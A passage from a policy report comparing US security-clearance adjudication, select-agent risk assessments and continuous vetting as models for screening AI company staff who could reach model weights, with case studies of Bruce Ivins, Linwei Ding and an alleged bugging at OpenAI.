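OPM responded in February 2014 by reserving the final quality review for federal employees, and it let its contracts with USIS lapse later that year. In 2015 OPM disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. The records included completed SF-86 forms, which list debts, relatives and foreign friends. The breach led to a larger reorganisation, in which the government set up a new investigations bureau in 2016 and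 moved the work to DCSA in 2019. An AI company that collected similar answers from its staff would hold information that intelligence services could use to recruit them, and would have to guard it almost as carefully as the weights.

DCSA still uses contractors for part of the fieldwork. Investigators must now complete training to national standards, but training does not show whether their reports are accurate. They are also under pressure to work quickly again, with a target of 45 days for a Top Secret-level investigation. In its 2026 plan, DCSA promises to make its recent gains in volume permanent and "prove the quality behind them", which suggests it does not yet have that proof.

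## How adjudicators weigh the whole person

An adjudicator, not the investigator who questions the applicant and his neighbours, decides whether to clear him. The adjudicator reads the finished file and judges whether everything in it, good and bad, adds up to an acceptable risk, which no SRA analyst considers. *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2017, sets the rules for that judgement and binds every federal agency that grants clearances.

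### Thirteen guidelines and one judgement

SEAD 4 took effect on 8 June 2017 and replaced all earlier criteria. ODNI does not appear to have revised it since. The Pentagon's Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), whose judges hear disputes over contractors' clearances, still applied the 2017 text in a July 2026 decision, *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) also describes SEAD 4 as the current standard. Vetting reform has so far changed the investigations and the questionnaire but not these criteria.

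Three of ODNI's thirteen guidelines concern a person's loyalties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Another four cover personal conduct, sexual behaviour, crime and work outside the job. The rest deal with money, alcohol, drugs, mental health, the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems. Each guideline explains why the subject matters, then lists facts that could raise a concern and facts that could mitigate it, meaning reduce it enough to allow a clearance. For example, unpaid debts could raise a concern, and a layoff that caused them, followed by steady repayment, could mitigate it.

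Adjudicators connect the two lists through what SEAD 4 calls an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, not through a formula. They consider how serious the conduct was, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, and how likely it is to happen again. They also consider the person's motive, the person's age at the time, whether the person took part voluntarily, whether the person has changed, and whether the conduct exposes the person to pressure.

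These nine factors fit cases of misconduct well, because a man who drove drunk at 22 can grow up and stop drinking. They fit foreign ties less well, because an applicant whose parents live abroad has done nothing to regret or outgrow. His case depends almost entirely on the risk that someone could pressure him.

The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant whose case is evenly balanced is refused clearance. The rule is meant to reduce the number of dangerous people cleared, even though more trustworthy people are refused as a result. The number of additional refusals depends partly on how readily an individual adjudicator feels doubt.

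### The same facts under the SRA

Someone who fits none of the SRA's listed categories passes the FBI's check, although the regulators can still refuse access on safety grounds. Clearance adjudicators have much more freedom. Under the personal conduct guideline, they can refuse a clearance over adverse information that no other guideline covers, or over several minor problems that would each be harmless alone. But they can forgive things that would disqualify someone under the SRA.

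| Fact about the applicant | SRA | Clearance under SEAD 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A felony conviction from 20 years ago | Bars access unless a court expunges it | Time and good conduct can mitigate it |
| Good evidence of a crime, but no charge | Does not count | Can count against the applicant |
| Marijuana use that ended six months ago | Bars access | Can be mitigated, though some agencies want a longer break |
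| Wealth with no visible source | Does not count | Raises a concern about crime, including espionage |
| Parents living in China | Does not count | Raises a concern that the applicant must overcome |

The clearance system has a few fixed bars of its own, which Congress added in 2008. No agency may clear a current unlawful drug user or an addict. For the most sensitive categories, including Sensitive Compartmented Information, Congress also excluded people who were sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year, people with a dishonourable discharge, and people whom a court or agency has declared mentally incompetent. An agency can waive those three bars but not the one on drug use.

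Agencies can also grant a clearance on condition that the person accepts extra monitoring, restricted access or regular checks of his finances. They can grant one despite a serious gap in the investigation, such as a period of six months or more in the past five years for which investigators found nothing at all. A citizen who spent last year in a country where nobody could check on him would have such a gap. The agency must record this decision as a "deviation", so the next official who reads the file will know that the person received less scrutiny than usual.

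### The guidelines that bear most on espionage

ODNI acknowledges that no positive test for allegiance exists, so adjudicators can only look for signs of disloyalty, such as involvement in espionage or sabotage, training for it, or sympathy with people who commit it. Brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest can count as mitigation. The allegiance guideline may catch someone who has been open about his views, but a foreign service would take care that an agent it planted showed none of these signs.

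Foreign preference concerns conduct that puts another country first, such as taking a job with a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport. A second citizenship does not by itself disqualify an applicant. Before 2017, some agencies, including the Pentagon, made dual citizens renounce the other citizenship or give up the passport. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) described the end of that practice as a major shift that had gone largely unnoticed. An applicant who satisfies a judge on this guideline can still be refused a clearance over foreign influence. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 11-05102* (2012), the judge accepted that the applicant did not prefer another country but refused the clearance because of his contacts in China.

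The financial guideline addresses two dangers. Someone deep in debt may be tempted to sell secrets, and someone with unexplained wealth may already have sold them. Adjudicators care more about how the person dealt with a debt than about its size. This guideline may work less well at an AI company, because few highly paid researchers will have debts they cannot repay, and a payment from a foreign intelligence service would be harder to notice among large salaries and share sales.

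The personal conduct guideline is mainly about honesty. Refusing to cooperate or to answer an investigator truthfully normally ends the application. An applicant who left something out can mitigate the omission by correcting it promptly, before anyone confronts him. The guideline also covers secrets that a foreign service could use for blackmail. An applicant can reduce that danger, for example by telling his family about an affair.

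Three other guidelines would have applied to Linwei Ding, the Google engineer. His undisclosed companies in China fall under the guideline on outside activities. His uploads fall under the guidelines on protected information and information technology, both of which cover an employer's proprietary data as well as government secrets. An adjudicator could have refused him under any of the three, but only if someone had discovered the conduct it covers.

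### An engineer with parents in China

The foreign influence guideline matters most for a workforce with many immigrants. Suppose an engineer came from China as a student, became a US citizen and now needs a Secret clearance. Her retired parents live in Chengdu, and she phones them every week. Her house, savings and pension are in the United States. She has reported all of this on her form, and nobody suspects her of anything.

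The concern is that Chinese officials could threaten or reward her parents to influence her. Under SEAD 4, foreign contacts count against an applicant if they create a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation. DOHA defines this as more than the normal risk of having a relative who lives under a foreign government. The adjudicator also asks whether her wish to help her family could conflict with her duty to protect secrets.

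How much an applicant's foreign relatives matter depends heavily on the country. Adjudicators consider whether its government is known to target Americans for sensitive information, and DOHA's judges also look at its human rights record and its respect for the law. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 23-01677* (2024), an applicant with a sibling and an uncle in Taiwan received a clearance. DOHA's Appeal Board, which reviews the judges' decisions, treats countries as hostile if their policies consistently threaten US security. Applicants with relatives in such countries, including China, bear a "very heavy burden" of persuasion.

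The engineer can offer several mitigating facts:

- Her parents are retired and hold no official position. This could make it unlikely that she would ever have to choose between them and the United States.
- She has deep and longstanding ties to America, including her home, her career and her citizenship. An adjudicator could expect her to put American interests first in a conflict.
- She has no money or property in China, so officials there have no financial hold on her.

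She cannot claim that the contact is casual and infrequent, because the Appeal Board has treated even a call every two or three months as frequent.

One adjudicator might grant the clearance, reasoning that her whole adult life is in America, that China has no particular reason to notice two pensioners, and that a woman who reported her family ties so fully would also report a threat. Another could accept all of that and still refuse, because her parents depend on a state that could stop their pensions or prevent them from leaving. Her American assets show that she is attached to the United States, but they don't protect her parents or lessen her concern for them.

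The two adjudicators disagree about what she would do if someone threatened her parents, and neither can test his prediction. If the second adjudicator cannot rule out the danger, the doubt rule supports his position.

### What DOHA's judges decided

The engineer who was refused in July 2026 had a very similar life. He came to the United States in 2006, earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering there, and became a citizen in 2022. He and his wife had renounced their Chinese citizenship, owned a home in America and had three American daughters. He had no property or bank account in China. His supervisor called him one of the company's top employees.

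The engineer's parents still lived in China. His mother had been a front desk clerk at a hospital. His father, once a clerk in a government agency, had retired in 2007 because of disability and had a stroke. The engineer spoke to them once or twice a week and expected to inherit their flat, worth $100,000 to $150,000, which he planned to sell. The judge dismissed the concern about his wife's parents because they had moved to the United States. But he found that China could pressure the engineer through his own parents, for example by stopping any pension they received, and that his American ties did not outweigh this risk.

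In December 2025, a different judge ruled for another applicant, even though the government alleged that his wife was a Chinese citizen who worked for the Chinese government. According to DOHA, the allegations also covered his wife's parents, other relatives and drug use. Judging by those allegations, his ties to China look at least as strong as the engineer's. The government appealed, so the grant was not final.

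The appeal board can reverse a judge's decision to grant a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Legal Considerations for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants with Foreign Property* (2025) describes an applicant who stood to inherit a $350,000 property in Hong Kong. A judge cleared him in February 2025, but he lost on appeal because most of his assets were there. DOHA's *Appeal Board Decision* (2025), dated 12 May, is probably the ruling in his case, since it concerns a clearance granted on the same day in February. The location of an applicant's savings can therefore decide a case against him, although the refused engineer lost even with his savings in the right country.

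Business ties seem easier to overcome. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (2026), a Spanish-born professor at a leading American university received a clearance although he had founded two companies with former doctoral students from China. He had also advised research bodies and companies with Spanish government funding. By the time of the decision, one student had left the first company, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second from 30 percent to 5 percent. The professor resigned from two Spanish advisory boards less than two weeks after his hearing. In *ISCR Case No. 08-06473* (2011), another judge cleared an applicant who had business contacts, an old friend and a small bank account in China.

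An applicant can sell shares, close an account or leave a board, but he cannot change who his parents are. Contacting them less often may not help either, because the Appeal Board gives more weight to what people did before they applied. In February 2026, it discounted the fact that an applicant's wife had reduced contact with her parents to improve his chances.

### Refusal and appeal for contractors

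If DCSA's adjudicators cannot find that clearing a contractor is clearly consistent with national security, the agency sends him a statement of reasons. It lists the facts that worry the government and the guideline each one falls under. The applicant admits or denies each allegation in writing, adds his explanation, and can request a hearing before a DOHA judge.

At the hearing, a government lawyer presents the case against the applicant, who can bring documents, witnesses and his own lawyer. The refused engineer submitted 15 exhibits, and his hearing took place by video. The government must support any disputed fact with "substantial evidence", which can fall short of showing that the fact is probably true. This standard seldom matters in foreign-influence cases, because the applicant has usually disclosed his foreign ties himself. Once the government has established those ties, he must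 show why he should have a clearance anyway.

Some hearings end without a dispute. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 25-00181* (2026), the judge proposed deciding in favor of a 29-year-old applicant without a full analysis, and the government did not object. The foreign contacts at issue dated from his childhood, and he had not been in direct contact with them for more than ten years.

Either the contractor or the government can appeal the judge's decision to the Appeal Board. A contractor therefore gets a fuller hearing than a scientist who fails an SRA and has to appeal in writing. DOHA also publishes its judges' reasons, with identifying details removed, so later applicants and their lawyers can see which arguments have worked.

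The disadvantage is that disputed cases can take years. The engineer waited almost 19 months from his application to his refusal, and the professor waited nearly three years for his clearance. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 25-00460* (2026), another foreign-influence case, the applicant submitted his questionnaire in September 2022, received a statement of reasons in June 2025 and lost in May 2026. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2025), the stage from the statement of reasons to the decision alone took 32 months. The average investigation times of 57 and 82 days are a poor guide to how long a disputed case will last. Few AI companies would hold a job open for three years, so a researcher could lose the post long before he won his case.

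### How often agencies refuse

No recent official rate of denials or revocations seems to be public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Clearance Policy*, ODNI calculated the percentages for fiscal year 2019 but blacked them out in the report it released under the Freedom of Information Act. The same report showed that approvals, including renewals, had risen by 44 percent in a year.

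DOHA's decisions cannot fill this gap. Its judges see only contractors whom adjudicators declined to clear and who contested that decision, so a count of wins and losses would not show how the average applicant fares. People who withdraw, or whose employer loses patience, may never appear in the decisions.

Many people pass without anyone weighing their lives in detail, because a service called eVetting automatically approves simple cases. OPM's *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* reports 102,100 favourable eVetting decisions across 34 agencies in the 2025 fiscal year, though this total may include jobs that need no clearance. The Performance Accountability Council counted 39 agencies using the service by mid-2026. Automation leaves adjudicators more time for difficult cases, but a well-prepared spy would try to make their own case simple enough for automatic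 approval.

### The dispute over fairness

The National Security Law Firm argues in *Most People Encounter SEAD-4 Too Late—and Misunderstand It Immediately* that SEAD 4 gives adjudicators a way to justify a decision but doesn't determine what they decide. The firm makes money representing worried applicants, so it has an interest in making the system look unpredictable.

DOHA's record partly supports the complaint, however. In 2019 the Appeal Board reversed a judge's decision to clear a woman whose mother was in Hong Kong, ruling that he had underestimated the threat from China. In 2020 it reversed a clearance for someone with relatives in Russia. In both cases the judge and the board reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

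Contested cases are probably harder than most, so these reversals do not show how often adjudicators disagree over ordinary files. To find that out, the government could give the same files to several adjudicators and compare their decisions. The reversals may make later decisions more consistent, since judges must take account of them, but they do so by making it harder for anyone with close family in a hostile country to win.

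A more serious criticism is that the foreign-influence guideline burdens people because of their ancestry. SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination by race or national origin, and the guideline depends on where an applicant's relatives and interests are. An engineer of Irish descent who marries into a family in Shanghai faces the heavy burden that an engineer of Chinese descent with no ties to China does not. In practice, though, most people with parents in China are Chinese immigrants and their children, so the burden falls mainly on them.

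The government replies that refusing a clearance does not mean judging the applicant disloyal. The judge in the July 2026 case said so explicitly, and the Appeal Board has explained that even someone of the highest character could be tempted to put relatives abroad first. Walsh and colleagues, who wrote their guide for the government, add that no country is blacklisted and that adjudicators consider each case individually. They also point applicants to a separate 2025 RAND guide on the concerns of dual and naturalised citizens.

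This reply addresses the charge that the government calls immigrants disloyal, but not the complaint about unequal treatment. Losing a clearance because of his parents does the same damage to an applicant's career whether or not anyone doubts his loyalty. The lack of a blacklist is also less reassuring when judges start from a strong presumption against people with close family in certain countries.

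The evidence behind that presumption is incomplete. In the engineer's case, the judge noted that about 80 percent of the Justice Department's economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This is good evidence that China wants American technology, but it does not show how many people with parents in China give in to pressure, or whether they give in more often than colleagues whom a foreign service could reach through money or resentment.

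## Checks that continue after access is granted

An adjudicator can only weigh what has already happened. Someone who receives access in March may fall behind on a loan in June and meet a foreign recruiter in October, and neither event will be in the file the adjudicator reviewed. Both the SRA and the clearance system therefore keep checking people after approving them, but for different changes.

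### SRA renewals and alerts

The three-year limit on an SRA was originally five years, according to early CDC guidance. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) explains the change. A working group set up under a January 2009 presidential order recommended it so that the government would learn sooner if a scientist had become a restricted person. Laboratories objected to the extra work for themselves and the FBI. CDC answered that it had used the three-year cycle since June 2011 and had noticed no added burden. It cited the FBI's view that the shorter cycle improves security, but did not say how many restricted people the change had helped identify.

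Between renewals, the FBI relies on automatic alerts. Its Rap Back service keeps the fingerprints of people in positions of trust and compares them with new prints that police submit. If police arrest a scientist who has passed an SRA, the service notifies BRAG. The FBI says agencies that use Rap Back can also ask to be notified of new warrants or the outcome of a case.

A second alert comes from the Department of Homeland Security's fingerprint system. BRAG automatically enrols every foreign-born applicant and receives a notice whenever someone later submits matching fingerprints to that system, presumably at a border inspection or with an immigration application. The notice may show that the person has travelled, but not whom they met. Naturalised citizens count as foreign-born, so this monitoring covers an American born in Shanghai but not one born in Ohio.

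In July 2024 the FBI was monitoring 8,721 people for the CDC and 2,015 for the Agriculture Department's inspection service. Neither alert would show if one of them had run up debts, taken a second job or made a new foreign friend. The FBI's overview doesn't mention any automatic alert from the classified databases that its analysts search at the start. If an intelligence agency began to suspect a scientist a month after his approval, BRAG might not find out until his renewal almost three years later, unless someone told it directly.

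### Suitability assessments for Tier 1 select agents

In 2012 the government decided that the SRA was not enough by itself for the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1 select agents, which include Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Wolinetz and colleagues, 2013) traces the decision to 2008, when a commission created by Congress warned of a biological attack and Bruce Ivins, the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, killed himself.

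Under the eCFR, a laboratory may give access to Tier 1 select agents only to people who have passed both an SRA and the laboratory's own suitability assessment, and it must keep assessing them afterwards. Its security plan must include ways for employees to report incidents or conditions that could affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and the laboratory must train employees to report them. It must also brief employees every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

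The regulation leaves the content of the assessment to the laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests a whole-person assessment much like the one adjudicators make for a clearance. The laboratory can check the applicant's past jobs and degrees, interview him, and ask his references whether he has conflicting allegiances or seems vulnerable to coercion. Several arrests without a conviction, which have no effect on an SRA, can count as a worrying pattern. For supervisors, the guidance suggests looking at complaints against them and how long their staff stay. Credit checks and drug tests are optional.

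Once the person has access, the laboratory can review his work and his attitude to security each year, recheck his criminal record and visa status, and consider whether he still needs access. If it discovers that he has become a restricted person, its Responsible Official must remove his access immediately and inform the regulators. For anything less serious, the laboratory decides what to do.

This freedom lets a small university laboratory and a large company each build a programme that fits, but it also lets a weak programme comply. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, inspectors check at a minimum that the laboratory has a formal description of its programme and has enrolled and trained the workers involved. Inspectors can therefore confirm that employees know how to report a colleague, but not whether they would do so.

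Smallpox has the strictest rule. Anyone with independent, unescorted access to the virus needs a Top Secret clearance as well as the SRA and the suitability assessment. The CDC first proposed a clearance for everyone with access, but realised this would prevent its researchers from working with foreign colleagues, such as representatives of the World Health Organization. The final rule lets approved foreign scientists work with the virus under escort. An AI company could try this for researchers who cannot obtain a clearance, though it is harder for an escort to judge what a line of code will do than to see a scientist take a vial from a freezer.

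### What scientists objected to

The CDC's original proposal required laboratories to ensure that staff were "trustworthy and behaving in a manner that upholds public health and safety". Commenters called this standard subjective and hard to enforce, and the agency dropped it. They also complained that the suitability requirements were too vague to be useful or would force employers to break privacy laws or union contracts. The agency kept these requirements broad, but its guidance now states that they do not override employment or privacy law, so a laboratory cannot use them to justify a check that state law prohibits.

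More objections came up at a meeting of scientists, administrators and security experts in April 2013, less than three weeks after the new requirements took effect. Researchers worried about who would see their health records and other personal information, and some institutions responded by separating the parts of the assessment. Participants pointed out that a scientist on a vetting committee might approve a newcomer because their own research depended on the newcomer's project. They blamed unfamiliar suitability rules and shrinking budgets for the loss of staff, and administrators said they struggled to explain why the extra security was necessary.

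Because the requirements were so new, the complaints are better evidence of laboratories' fears than of the rules' effects. According to Berger and colleagues, few if any participants discussed trustworthiness, vulnerability, or elicitation, which means drawing out information through seemingly innocent conversation. These subjects matter most in defending against a foreign intelligence service. An AI company could easily make the same mistake, putting its effort into forms and committees while its employees remain unsure what a recruitment attempt looks like.

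Reporting by colleagues also suffers because people are reluctant to get a friend into trouble over something that may be harmless. Some colleagues of Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents online, noticed worrying behaviour but did not pass on everything they knew. Over-reporting is also likely in a laboratory with many foreign researchers, where colleagues may report a Chinese engineer for phone calls in Mandarin that an investigator would consider insignificant.

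### From reinvestigations to continuous vetting

For decades, the government reinvestigated people with Secret clearances about every ten years and people with Top Secret clearances about every five. If police arrested someone a year after he received a Secret clearance and nobody reported it, the government might not find out for another nine years. Reinvestigations also occupied investigators who could have been working on new applicants, even when little in the person's life had changed.

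In January 2021, the Director of National Intelligence and the acting head of the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to replace these reinvestigations, in phases, with continuous vetting. Computers check cleared people against criminal, terrorism, financial, credit and public records for as long as they hold a clearance. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the number of reinvestigations scheduled had fallen from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026.

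Standards issued by ODNI and OPM require a person's agency to review each alert about him, decide whether it needs more investigation, and consider whether the new fact changes the earlier decision to trust him. The agency must treat information from inside the agency, including what the person reports about himself, in the same way. An alert does not automatically end a clearance. A missed loan payment, for example, might lead only to a request for bank statements. But if an alert points to an imminent and serious threat, the agency must act at once.

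This follow-up requires staff. DCSA's number of unfinished investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the council attributes the rise partly to enquiries prompted by alerts. An AI company that paid for automated monitoring but didn't hire people to follow up on the results would accumulate unexamined warnings.

Continuous vetting brings much faster news of anything that enters a database, but it probably also reduces the chance of hearing what only a friend or neighbour knows. A Top Secret reinvestigation sent investigators back to talk to the person and to people around him, who might know about a new business or a foreign partner. Under the new system, if no record triggers an alert and nobody reports a concern, investigators may never speak to the person's colleagues again. The government still asks clearance holders to update their questionnaire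 every five years, but they supply the answers themselves.

### Enrolment and delays in 2026

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) announced that the entire national security workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) repeats this as the council's claim. But enrolled workers may not yet be subject to every check. After a pilot with a few companies, DCSA (2026) planned to begin extending Rap Back to cleared contractors more widely in April 2026, more than a year after the council's announcement.

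DCSA is adding the contractors in three phases. It starts with people whose fingerprints it has received since May 2018, then adds those whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010. People with no prints on file come last, and as of February 2026 DCSA had no date for them. Until they are added, the government presumably learns of their arrests through slower searches or from the people themselves. The FBI was already describing Rap Back as part of its monitoring for the SRA in July 2024. The SRA covers far fewer people, and they all have to give fingerprints when they apply.

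The government is also extending continuous vetting to workers without clearances. By the end of June 2026 it had enrolled 78 percent of everyone it intends to cover, but 54 percent of people in non-sensitive public trust positions, a group the council had aimed to finish by September 2025. The council rated its progress on managing risk "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting limited how well it worked.

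Computer systems are a large part of the problem. Czyz (2026) told Congress on behalf of the GAO in *Personnel Vetting* that the Pentagon had expected to complete its new vetting system in 2019 and now aims for fiscal year 2027. The Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on the new and older systems by 2024, and it projects spending another $2.2 billion through 2031. The GAO still considers the schedule unreliable. An AI company would need a much smaller system to vet a few thousand employees, but it would also need a lawful way to obtain the records, since it cannot simply subscribe to a federal service such as Rap Back as a government agency can.

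### Foreign contacts and travel

Databases seldom record friendships, so the clearance system requires people to report foreign ties themselves. This duty comes from Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which took effect in 2017. People with clearances must report private foreign travel, normally in advance, and any contact with someone they know or suspect is from a foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information, but not a single chat with a tourist.

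The directive also covers arrests, attempts to coax or blackmail someone into revealing classified information, and debts more than 120 days overdue. People with Top Secret clearances have to report more, including foreign bank accounts, property and business interests. Employees must also report certain behaviour by cleared colleagues, such as unexplained wealth.

The SRA has no equivalent duty. A laboratory with Tier 1 select agents could write one into its suitability programme. The regulation does not mention foreign contacts or travel, but its phrase "incidents or conditions" is broad enough to include a foreign approach. An AI company that wanted such a rule would have to decide which relationships matter, because its employees' friends, partners and former classmates are often foreign. It could require employees to report anyone outside the company, of any nationality, who shows an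 unusual interest in the weights or their security. This would also cover a recruiter who hides which country he works for.

### A debt, a friendship and an arrest

Suppose an employee gains access in month 0 and has no problems at the time. In month 8 he stops repaying a loan. In month 14 he befriends a foreign consultant, who pays him in cash for advice on the technology industry. In month 20 police arrest him for drunk driving, a first offence with a maximum sentence of less than a year. The table shows when each event would probably come to light under each system. For the older clearance system, the later dates are when the next reinvestigation would take place.

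| Event | SRA alone | SRA with a Tier 1 suitability programme | Clearance with periodic reinvestigations | Clearance with continuous vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, month 8 | Never, because the FBI does not check debts | When he or a colleague reports it, or at an optional credit check | Month 12 if he reports it on time; otherwise month 60 (Top Secret) or 120 (Secret) | Soon after the missed payments appear in credit records |
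| Foreign contact, month 14 | Only if an agency comes to suspect him, and perhaps not until renewal in month 36 | When he or a colleague reports it, if the laboratory asks for such reports | When he or a colleague reports it; otherwise month 60 or 120 | When he or a colleague reports it; otherwise perhaps at the questionnaire update in month 60 |
| Arrest, month 20 | Soon after police submit his fingerprints | Through the same FBI alert, his own report or a review of criminal records | When he reports it; otherwise month 60 or 120 | Soon after police submit his fingerprints, if Rap Back covers him |

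BRAG would learn of the arrest quickly but could not classify him as a restricted person, because the possible sentence is too short. It would not know about the debt or the consultant. At his renewal in month 36, he could answer all nine questions on the form truthfully and receive another three years of access.

Under continuous vetting, an investigator might contact him about the debt in month 9 or 10. He could explain it, agree to a repayment plan and keep his clearance, all before he meets the consultant. The consultant's payments might help him clear the debt, so his credit record would improve while the risk increased. The arrest in month 20 would give the agency a second reason to look at him. If an investigator questioned him about his drinking and his money and then spoke to his colleagues, one of them might mention the consultant, six months after the two men met.

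## What each system would catch, tested on cases and error rates

Real cases are messier than the imaginary one of the employee with the loan and the consultant, and reviewers already know how they ended. Dinner with a foreign official may look sinister after an arrest, even if it looked like ordinary networking a month earlier. A fair test has to establish which facts existed when each check would have taken place, and whether that check would have found them.

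### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. His case tests vetting only if the FBI's conclusion was correct.

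Ivins held a Secret clearance. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of psychiatrists and other specialists, studied his medical records with a federal court's permission and reported on them in *The Amerithrax Case* (2010). The panel concluded that he already had a long psychiatric history when the Army hired him in 1980, and that this history would have disqualified him from the clearance if the Army had known about it. He was obsessed with a women's student society, broke into its houses, and stole a laboratory notebook from a researcher who belonged to it. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. According to the panel, Army staff could have found the disqualifying information in his medical records if they had pursued it.

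The SRA did not exist in 2001, and it would probably not have stopped Bruce Ivins if it had. No court had convicted him of a crime, declared him mentally incompetent or committed him to an institution. He kept working with anthrax after the SRA became mandatory in 2003, so he presumably passed one. He also passed a polygraph in 2002, although the Justice Department later said he had used techniques to beat it.

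A whole-person assessment could have excluded him only if somebody had read the records. The panel knew whom the FBI blamed when it opened the file, so the warning may look clearer in hindsight than it was. Most people with a long psychiatric history never hurt anyone, and SEAD 4 now forbids adjudicators to hold counselling by itself against an applicant. The burglaries and the poisoning plan were much stronger evidence than any diagnosis, but no police record linked him to the burglaries, and he described the plan in confidence. An AI company that treated therapy as a warning sign would also give troubled employees a reason to avoid seeking it.

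Colleagues might have been a better source of information about Ivins, who described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a former co-worker in 2000. Laboratories with Tier 1 select agents must now run suitability programmes that ask employees to report such signs, though a friend might still have kept quiet.

### Linwei Ding at Google

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven counts of stealing trade secrets stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's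 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding came to the United States as a student in 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He was presumably on a visa when Google hired him in May 2019, but he would have passed an SRA, because China is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism and nothing published suggests that he had a criminal record. His approval would have come up for renewal in May 2022, the month he began uploading Google's files, and he could have answered all nine questions on the form truthfully. When he flew to China that October, the FBI might have learned of the trip from the Homeland Security fingerprint alert, but the alert would not have shown that he was there for business meetings.

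As a foreign citizen, Ding could not have held an ordinary clearance. If he had been a citizen, an investigator in 2019 could have asked about relatives and friends in China, but the secret jobs were still three years away. Under the older system, his next Top Secret reinvestigation would have fallen in 2024, after he had resigned. Continuous vetting would have given the government a better chance, because he would have had to report his trips in advance. He probably would have hidden them. He did not tell Google about either Chinese company, and while he was in China someone scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work. But a hidden trip, unlike a hidden friendship, leaves a record at the border, which a private employer cannot consult. A government investigator who compared that record with the trips he reported could have caught the omission.

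Google's own monitoring exposed Ding, but slowly. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the allegations in the first indictment. Ding copied text into a notes application and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, Google learned that he had uploaded some files, and an internal investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned only after he resigned that he had pitched his own company to Chinese investors.

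The August ruling is a problem for copying the SRA's ground for denying access to suspected foreign agents, because Ding may have been stealing mainly for himself. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, after the uploads that the jury considered. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator could have refused him a clearance over the undisclosed companies without deciding whether China's government was behind them.

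### The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is awaiting trial on a charge he denies. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to use, but had not filmed anyone installing the device. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it showed him checking behind the television (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026).

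FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, but not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since claimed in court filings that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September, and that he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the same period. They also say that he used an OpenAI tool to look for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and that he had contact with the minister, according to a Financial Times report relayed in the Romanian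 broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

Alfozan's lawyers reject the suggestion that he was spying. William Pernik, who first represented him, pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him as a foreign agent and asked people not to draw conclusions from his nationality. David Rizk, his current lawyer, told the court that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government". The defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse purpose. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, which a Saudi military officer later rebooked. The defence says the officer is a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem. Both accounts appear in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

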